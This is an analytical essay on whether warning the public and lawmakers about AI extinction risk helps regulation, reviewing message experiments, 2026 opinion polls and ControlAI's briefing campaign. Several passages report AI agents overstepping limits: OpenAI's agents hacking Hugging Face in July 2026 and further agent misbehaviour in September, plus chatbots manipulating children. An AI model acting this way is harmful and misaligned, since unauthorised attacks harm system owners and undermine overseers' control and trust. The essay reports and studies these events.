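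The praise for his book supports this only weakly. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and people who agree to read a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may be unusually open to its argument. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, according to Persuasion, but sales don't show that it changed a law. The friend who worked on SB 1047 also objected that even if candour worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

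Other campaigners would begin with harms people can already see, such as chatbots that manipulate children, and bring up extinction later, though they may be just as worried about it. They argue that companies' lobbyists usually win when few voters are paying attention, so AI rules will survive only if the public is organised, and people organise around specific harms they think they can prevent. Governments could then extend the resulting rules on testing, audits and incident reports to more dangerous systems.

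Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is the model for people who hope that rules about children's chatbots will grow into limits on recursive self-improvement. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, her father campaigned against the harmful content that social media had shown her, and the eventual law covered far more than that content. But nobody has shown that rules about chatbots would expand to cover recursive self-improvement. Parliament could pass a good law on chatbots, and the public might then consider the problem solved.

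Critch and Krueger give each side some support. They point out that many principles for preventing extinction have present-day counterparts, so work on nearer harms can be useful preparation. They also warn that safety methods which work on today's systems but fail on more powerful ones could create "a false sense of security".

The two positions partly concern different audiences. Soares's best anecdotes are about officials who already worry, and plain speech may make their shared worry common knowledge. Campaigners who start with nearer harms are trying to recruit voters, many of whom don't worry about extinction or don't believe in it. A campaign could reasonably use both approaches, provided it doesn't tell voters it cares only about chatbots while telling ministers that everyone may die. If people spoke candidly, some would also give milder warnings than Soares does, since a scientist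 who puts the risk at 2 per cent can't honestly say that everyone will die.

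## What do experiments show about naming extinction to the public?

Whether a warning about extinction helps or hinders policy depends partly on how ordinary readers react to it. Researchers have mostly tested whether reading about extinction makes people stop caring about present harms, and whether it makes them want stricter rules.

### What supporters of the distraction hypothesis claim

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. A week later, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who complained that people who worry about AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

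Members of Britain's House of Lords similarly considered fears for human existence exaggerated, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. They said such fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation, but they also thought nobody could rule out a catastrophe. The same article objects that the fear of extinction comes mainly from wealthy people in rich countries, while misinformation was already doing damage in places such as Kenya before modern chatbots existed.

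Extinction may distract people because it makes a good story. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

Another explanation is that talk of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it, and that the hype draws attention away from the harms AI causes today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each link in this argument. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the warnings did attract investors, people would not necessarily neglect present harms, and AI companies have recently shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

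Experiments on readers test only whether naming extinction distracts readers, for example by making them stop worrying about biased hiring software. Institutions could also be distracted without any member of the public changing their mind. A newspaper might drop its story on the software to make room for one on extinction, or a ministry might move three of its five AI specialists to a new team on superintelligence.

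### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results they like.

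In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the last experiment, they used all three questions.

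The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so at the usual threshold of 0.05, about three tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines did nothing. The adjusted p-values account for the number of tests.

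| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
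| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate risks. Six of the seven estimates for those risks went up, though most of the increases could be due to chance.

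The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall, and the adjusted p-value narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. But the fall didn't recur in the larger June sample. Based on estimates from the published p-values, the June results on the ten-point scales are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points. If reading a few headlines distracts people from immediate harms at all, the effect is probably small.

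Participants in June also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, but they rated the two about equally on impact. That is odd if they understood existential risk to mean that everyone might die. Some people may give a high mark to anything serious, and a ten-point scale doesn't let anyone rate extinction as a thousand times worse than job losses.

Reading five headlines once is very different from seeing extinction on the front page for a year. The participants could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a parliamentary committee with ten days for AI hearings has one fewer for deepfakes for each day it devotes to superintelligence. A researcher looking for distraction in settings like this would have to count hearings, grants or news stories before and after a prominent warning. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks and to sign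 a petition for responsible AI development, which are closer to real choices, but the main text of their article covers only capability, likelihood and impact.

Hoes described the result carefully in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, is more accurate. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, institutions' agendas and regulators' attention.

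A survey by Clearer Thinking gives some further reason to doubt that individuals have a fixed supply of worry. Respondents who worried about one problem with AI tended to worry about the others. The survey covered 16 concerns, from job losses to plagiarism, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This doesn't show that one worry causes another, since some people may be more anxious in general or trust technology less.

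### Which message would make people act?

Even if naming extinction doesn't distract people, another message might do more to recruit them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

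Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Participants were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk came last.

In the paper's detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

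With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can change a theme's average. A mental health message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real scored badly enough to pull down the whole theme. Without it, participants picked the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Three different messages about extinction might also have scored better or worse, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than message style.

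### How a message can rank last and still persuade

The survey used maximum difference scaling, also called best-worst scaling. Participants have to choose among messages, which avoids the common problem of people rating everything highly. But the method measures how messages compare with one another, so it can't show whether any of them changes people's minds.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 100 people each see the same four messages and pick a best and a worst. A simple score for each message is the number of people who picked it as best minus the number who picked it as worst, divided by 100. In a separate experiment, researchers ask people whether they support a law that would license advanced AI. Some read no message, and the rest read one of the four before answering. Among those who read no message, 50 per cent support the law.

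| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score | Support for the law after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 | 58% |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 | 61% |
| Bioweapons | 12 | 30 | −0.18 | 57% |
| Extinction | 8 | 45 | −0.37 | 59% |

The extinction message ranks last of the four by a wide margin, yet it raises support for the law by nine points, compared with eight for the jobs message, which ranks first. The scores always add up to zero, so some messages must score below zero even if all of them are persuasive. One message would probably still rank first even if none of them worked.

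An average across the public also matters less to a campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers. In the example, the eight people who preferred the extinction message might write more letters than the 45 who preferred the one on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves recommend concentrating on receptive minorities, drawing on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. One promising group, which they call "World Guardians", votes and signs petitions more than most people and worries about problems in the wider world. But the researchers don't report how that group ranked the 18 messages.

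People may also misjudge what would make them act, and the survey didn't require them to sign anything. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a political solution, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme could therefore be a poor way to start a campaign.

A different question can produce a different ranking. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that people asked to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI rated "replacement" and "extinction" highest. This result is compatible with the best-worst survey, because someone can think extinction is the best reason to stop a technology and still be more likely to call their representative about a chatbot that upset their child.

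### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages might fail. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, so they defend themselves by clinging to their beliefs and dismissing the reminder. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" could catch people's attention and then provoke this defence. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people who work on AI safety misjudge how others will react because they are unusually able to think about their own deaths.

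However, weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and messages about them scored better. Focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. So reminders of death don't always put people off. Terror management theory might still explain the result if people avoid thinking about their own deaths more than other people's.

A second explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. Suppose an AI system's ability at some task doubles every four months. After three years it will have doubled nine times, making the system 512 times as capable. Someone who expects the same gain every four months as in the first four would predict that it will be only ten times as capable, and might find a story about near-term superintelligence absurd. But this explanation applies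 only to messages that depend on rapid growth, and someone can warn of extinction in a sentence without saying when or how it would happen.

The remaining explanation is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they can connect it with their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one. This fits the high scores for messages about jobs and children, but it fits the rest of the ranking less well. Far more people have experienced mental illness than an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, yet messages about such weapons scored higher than those about mental health.

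*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about AI risks. All the stories raised concern, but those about identifiable victims raised it more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. If extinction is too abstract, a warning that follows one family through a catastrophe might raise more concern than a sentence about humanity.

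Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took all three explanations from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that these apply to AI. In the Google search data they present, searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot. This suggests that one tragedy interested more people in regulation than two years of warnings did. But someone who read the extinction statement and wrote to their representative would not appear in the data unless they also searched for those terms.

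### From children's chatbots to catastrophic risk

Trippenbach and colleagues work in campaigning and policy. Two of them are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their survey supports the kind of campaign that organisations like these run. But they also take existential risk seriously and want governments to reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to hope that messages about it would fail.

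Like the other campaigners who would begin with nearer harms, they hope that rules prompted by job losses or chatbots would also help prevent a catastrophe. They point to environmental policy, where separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a lasting political cause. They say the same could happen with AI but don't predict that it will. Their survey didn't test whether someone recruited by a message about children would later support limits on superintelligence.

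### Fear, hope and support for rules

For her dissertation, a master's student at Oxford tested whether the tone of a warning matters. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI could lead to catastrophe if criminals or governments misused it or if people lost control of it. The fearful version discussed only the danger, the hopeful one emphasised promising work on reducing it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

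The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most. On a seven-point scale, 9 per cent of its readers rated existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk "extremely low".

All three articles also increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could easily have been due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations and would often miss a smaller one.

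The hopeful article had an advantage because readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. This is consistent with Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that fear appeals persuade better when they show that a remedy is effective. The article didn't seem to work by calming people down, since those who felt more afraid were also more likely to support regulation.

The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Fear may therefore work better in calls to stop development, and hope in calls to regulate it. Both the fearful and the hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about the risks or talk to someone about them.

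The student advised readers to treat her results with caution because she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She wrote only one article in each tone, so the articles may have differed in more than tone. The experiment does suggest that describing a catastrophe from AI can increase support for regulation, at least right after people read about it. It can't show whether an article about job losses would have increased support as much.

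Another experiment, run in May 2024 and published in 2025, used mock news stories about AI's everyday effects. Researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans. Some read a story about the benefits of AI, others read one about its risks, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Both stories covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. The negative story warned, for example, that students might no longer learn to write.

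On seven-point scales, the negative story reduced people's support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised the importance they gave federal regulation by 0.21 points. It also made them more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI. The positive story increased support for development by 0.24 points but didn't reduce support for regulation. So a story can increase support for regulation without mentioning extinction, though even one that makes people much more negative about AI may increase that support only slightly.

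The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a story, but the control group had no story to read. The groups may therefore have differed in patience as well as in what they read. The stories also combined several arguments, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2021, Brewer, Wilson and their co-authors showed some Americans a single sentence saying that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of people who read no such sentence and 59 per cent of those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems.

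A drop of three points is small, and the other dangers mentioned in the sentence could have caused it. Some participants also saw pictures, including menacing AIs from films. The pictures had no effect on their own, but they changed the effect of the text. The experiment took place before ChatGPT was released, when most people had never used AI that could hold a conversation, so the same sentence might have a different effect now.

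### Reactions to the Hugging Face attack

All these experiments took place before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, gives an early indication of how the hack may have changed people's reactions. Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a message, so researchers can see which parts they like.

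In July, participants supported six policies, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This suggests that campaigners may not need to mention extinction to win support for such measures. The script also cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to convince people that catastrophe was plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

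Before the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible. But the new script also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Engagious can't separate the effects of these changes, and focus groups are a poor guide to how common a reaction is in the population.

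The results still cast some doubt on how well the October 2025 survey describes current opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction seems abstract because people have experienced nothing similar. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and is still remote from most people's lives, but it is the kind of precedent that was missing. If they repeated their survey with a message linking the attack to extinction, the extinction theme might no longer come last.

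Some participants also doubted the remedies. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

### Testing the word itself

None of these experiments varied only the word "extinction" and measured support for a specific law. One newer paper, *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, reports two German experiments that compared messages about AI's risks with messages about progress, but they examined how people judge AI as a source of scientific information, not whether they support a law.

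A better test would be fairly simple to design. Everyone would read the same paragraph about a bill allowing a regulator to halt the training of a dangerous model. One group would also read that experts fear such a model "could cause human extinction", another that it "could cause a catastrophe", and a control group would read neither warning. If 60 per cent of the catastrophe group supported the bill, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference, and more than 4,000 for a three-point difference.

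Even then, the researchers would have measured only what people say they support. Someone may come to believe that extinction is more likely without wanting a new law, or want the law without ever contacting a representative. The studies above measured different steps between reading a message and acting on it, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

| Study | What differed between messages | Outcome measured | Main result |
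|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits | Belief | Existential headlines raised concern about existential risk and didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Six themes, with three messages each | Message preference | Jobs came first and existential risk last |
| Oxford dissertation | Fearful, hopeful or mixed article about catastrophe | Belief, policy support and intended action | Fear raised perceived risk most; all three articles raised support for regulation |
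| Media-framing experiment, 2024 | Story about AI's everyday benefits or harms | Belief and policy support | The negative story slightly increased support for federal regulation |
| Brewer and Wilson | One sentence about progress or danger, with or without a picture | Policy support | Support for developing AI was 55% after the warning and 58% without it |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | Stories about identifiable victims or statistics | Belief (concern about AI risks) | Identifiable victims raised concern more |
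| Engagious | Two scripts, tested in different months without random assignment | Reactions to messages and policy support | Participants supported specific policies regardless of whether they feared catastrophe |

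## How many people believe AI could end humanity?

In polls from September and October 2026, the share of Americans worried that AI might destroy humanity ranged from 33 to 73 per cent. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions. Some pollsters asked about concern, others about possible dangers or high risks, and a person with the same view can answer each differently.

### The polls of autumn 2026

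Public First, a British research firm, polled Americans for Politico in mid-September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent called it moderate. In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

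CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will misuse the models. This poll doesn't measure belief in extinction, since harming people falls well short of ending humanity.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 per cent of respondents were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample and dates.

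In a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 per cent of respondents saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. More respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent), the loss of many jobs (65 per cent), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62 per cent) and greater economic inequality (54 per cent).

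| Poll | Dates in 2026 | US adults | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064, online | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most worried |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
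| ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos | Published in October | Members of Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | Risk of human extinction | 33% high |

### How wording changes the figures

Suppose that, of 100 people, 10 think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will ever end humanity, 25 think the chance is 10 per cent, 30 think it is 2 per cent, 20 think it is one in a thousand, and 15 think it is zero. If a pollster asks whether AI *could* end humanity, 85 can truthfully say yes. Perhaps 65 are at least somewhat concerned, because even a 2 per cent chance of everyone dying is alarming. If people call a risk "high" when it reaches 10 per cent, 35 will call this one high. The pollster could therefore report 85, 65 or 35 per cent from the same opinions, depending on the question.

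The autumn polls look much more alike when only the strongest answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38 per cent were *very* concerned. In Politico's, 37 per cent called the risk significant or almost certain. ABC's 33 per cent is close to both. So the polls may have found roughly the same share of seriously worried people, even though their headline figures were 73, 63 and 33 per cent.

"Concerned" is especially ambiguous. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled 2,444 Americans in April 2023, pointed out that people might use it to describe how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. "High risk" is also ambiguous, since someone may call even a small chance of extinction a high risk because the outcome would be so bad.

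"Almost certain" is also easy to misread. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of Americans believe AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity", but Politico asked about a risk that it *could*. Some respondents may have meant only that the danger is real, and others may have answered carelessly. In a 2023 review of US polls, the research group AI Impacts noted that between 6 and 22 per cent of people in three surveys agreed that AI was already smarter than humans, and suggested that such surveys may attract many unserious answers.

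Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 per cent of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50. In a YouGov poll the same month that set no time limit, 44 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely.

### Has the fear grown since 2023?

Most of the earlier polls used wordings that nobody repeated in 2026:

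- In May 2023, 61 per cent of more than 4,400 adults told Reuters and Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk*.
- In July, 76 per cent of 1,001 registered voters said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, in a YouGov poll covered by The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, commissioned it.
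- Quinnipiac asked that year whether AI would threaten humanity or help it. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports that 54 per cent chose "threaten" and 31 per cent "help".
- The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, found in its 2023 AIMS survey that 48 per cent were concerned that AI "is likely to cause human extinction", and 52 per cent about the "possibility" that it would end the human race.

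Comparing the 76 per cent from 2023 with the 33 per cent from October 2026 suggests that fear more than halved, while comparing YouGov's 46 per cent "concerned" in April 2023 with Quinnipiac's 73 per cent in 2026 suggests a steep rise. The second comparison is better because both pollsters asked about concern and offered "very" and "somewhat" as answers. The share who were very concerned rose from 18 to 38 per cent. But YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and Quinnipiac about a possible threat to its survival, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

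Trippenbach and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025, when they wrote that concern about losing control of AI was "holding steady", at around 60 per cent. They cited a 2023 survey by the British government's technology department and the Seismic Foundation's survey of June 2025. The first covered one country and the second covered five, so similar percentages don't establish that opinion was steady. The Seismic survey alone can't show a fall either, because it measured opinion only once.

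The best evidence of a trend comes from a group that repeated its question. The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants more public awareness of the danger, asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It doesn't mention AI, so only people who already connect the two will write it down. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share who did:

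| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026, after the summer's incidents | 34% |

With samples of 300, the last jump of ten points would rarely happen by chance. But the participants were online volunteers, and the Observatory calls the method rough and doesn't think the 34 per cent means very much on its own.

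### Believing it and worrying about it

People can believe that AI might end humanity but seldom think about it. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 per cent of Americans worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. When it asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war. Two years later, respondents to a Seismic Foundation survey still ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

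By June 2026, AI seemed to have become a more prominent concern. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, conducted before the Hugging Face attack, just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). But people asked about the next five years may rank AI higher than people asked about today's problems, and "AI development" covers job losses as well as extinction.

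Americans who worry about AI are often worried about something other than it ending humanity. *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s analysis of the 2026 Clearer Thinking survey, found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most. When Quinnipiac asked which prospect was more concerning, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting autonomously.

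A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC shows why importance ratings are a poor guide to which AI risks are most on people's minds. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Respondents did not have to choose between the two. One of them, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned the killer robots of *The Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

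### Do people who expect extinction want stricter rules?

Many people want rules for AI without fearing for humanity's survival. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 73 per cent were concerned about human survival. So at least about half of the 27 per cent who expressed no such concern supported the standards. The gap was wider in 2023, when Rethink Priorities found that 70 per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, though only 22 per cent thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years.

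Believing that AI could cause extinction seems to matter more for support of tougher measures. In the Rethink Priorities poll, people who thought extinction more likely were also more likely to support a pause in some AI research, but the link with support for regulation was weak. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the AIMS data and found that people who perceived more risk were more likely to support both slowing AI and banning advanced systems. Trust in government also predicted support. These are correlations, so a general dislike of AI might explain both the fear and the wish for a ban.

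Expecting extinction and supporting a pause don't always go together. Rethink Priorities found that older people were less likely to expect extinction, yet the oldest group appeared the most supportive of a pause, so they must have had other reasons. In Politico's poll, 63 per cent of people saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity but only 48 per cent chose a pause, so at least 15 per cent saw the risk and didn't choose one.

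Wording affects answers about policy as much as answers about extinction. In 2023, YouGov tested three versions of a question about the six-month pause and found 58 to 61 per cent support. Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent support after telling people that "some" technology leaders had signed the pause letter, rather than "more than 1,000", and briefly giving the opposing view. In the AIMS survey, 71 per cent supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37 per cent opposed it when the question asked about opposition. Those figures add up to 108 per cent, so some people probably agree with whatever statement they are given.

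Results also depend on which answers a poll offers. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72 per cent of voters in the July 2023 YouGov poll preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up. When Public First offered the option of continuing at around the same pace, 39 per cent chose it and only 33 per cent wanted to slow down. In September 2026, Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. In the AIMS survey, 63 per cent backed a ban on AI smarter than humans, so a politician who proposes a ban on superintelligence can claim majority support, but the other polls suggest that many of those people would settle for less.

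### A party gap that changed direction

In 2023, Republicans were, if anything, more worried than Democrats. Reuters and Ipsos found that 70 per cent of Donald Trump's 2020 voters saw risks to humanity from AI, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's. In the July YouGov poll, the figures were 78 per cent for Republicans and 75 per cent for Democrats.

By autumn 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of Trump's. In ABC's poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The Associated Press found that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

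By then Trump had called the warnings a "hoax" and opposed a slowdown, so some of his supporters may have followed him. Different wording explains a reversal between the parties less easily than a change in the overall figure, since a frightening question should raise both parties' answers. Still, most Trump voters disagreed with the president about the danger, and the same share of Trump and Harris voters, 17 per cent, answered "almost certain". Travis M. also found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI.

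The partisan gap over policy is moderate. Fifty-eight per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters supported a pause, and slightly more Trump voters wanted to pause than to continue. Few Americans in the Associated Press poll thought either party was better at handling AI.

### Incidents or warnings?

Public First began Politico's poll on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The other autumn polls also came after both events. Respondents who said AI was dangerous may have been reacting to the attack, to company leaders' warnings, or to Amodei citing the attack as a reason for his warning.

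The warnings had reached most of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters and Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69 per cent had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good. Comparing people who did and didn't follow the news wouldn't isolate the effect of the warnings, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

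*More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55 per cent of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September, the figure was 53 per cent. Opinion on this question therefore worsened before the summer and didn't get worse after the attack and the warnings. This helps only a little in judging how many people believe AI could end humanity, because people may separate their daily lives from the survival of humanity.

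Reuters and Ipsos come closest to separating the two causes, because they also polled people in August, after the attack but before Amodei's essay. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. The rise could be chance or a response to September's reports of further misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. Even the August poll came after one prominent warning, *Pacing the Frontier*. Researchers could separate the effects by randomly assigning people who had heard of neither the attack nor the warnings to read about one, both or neither.

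## Do lawmakers act when told plainly of extinction risk?

Politicians may react to a private briefing differently from how the public answers a poll. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has briefed hundreds of politicians on the risk of extinction and asked them to take a public position. Its longest-running campaign is in Britain.

### How the campaign works

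ControlAI started contacting British politicians in late 2024, when it knew nobody in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, the policy adviser who gave most of the briefings, explains the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She first looked for politicians already interested in AI, which was slow. She then wrote to politicians she had never met and followed up until they answered. Those who agreed got a 45-minute briefing, usually from two members of staff. She asked them to support a public statement and to introduce her to colleagues.

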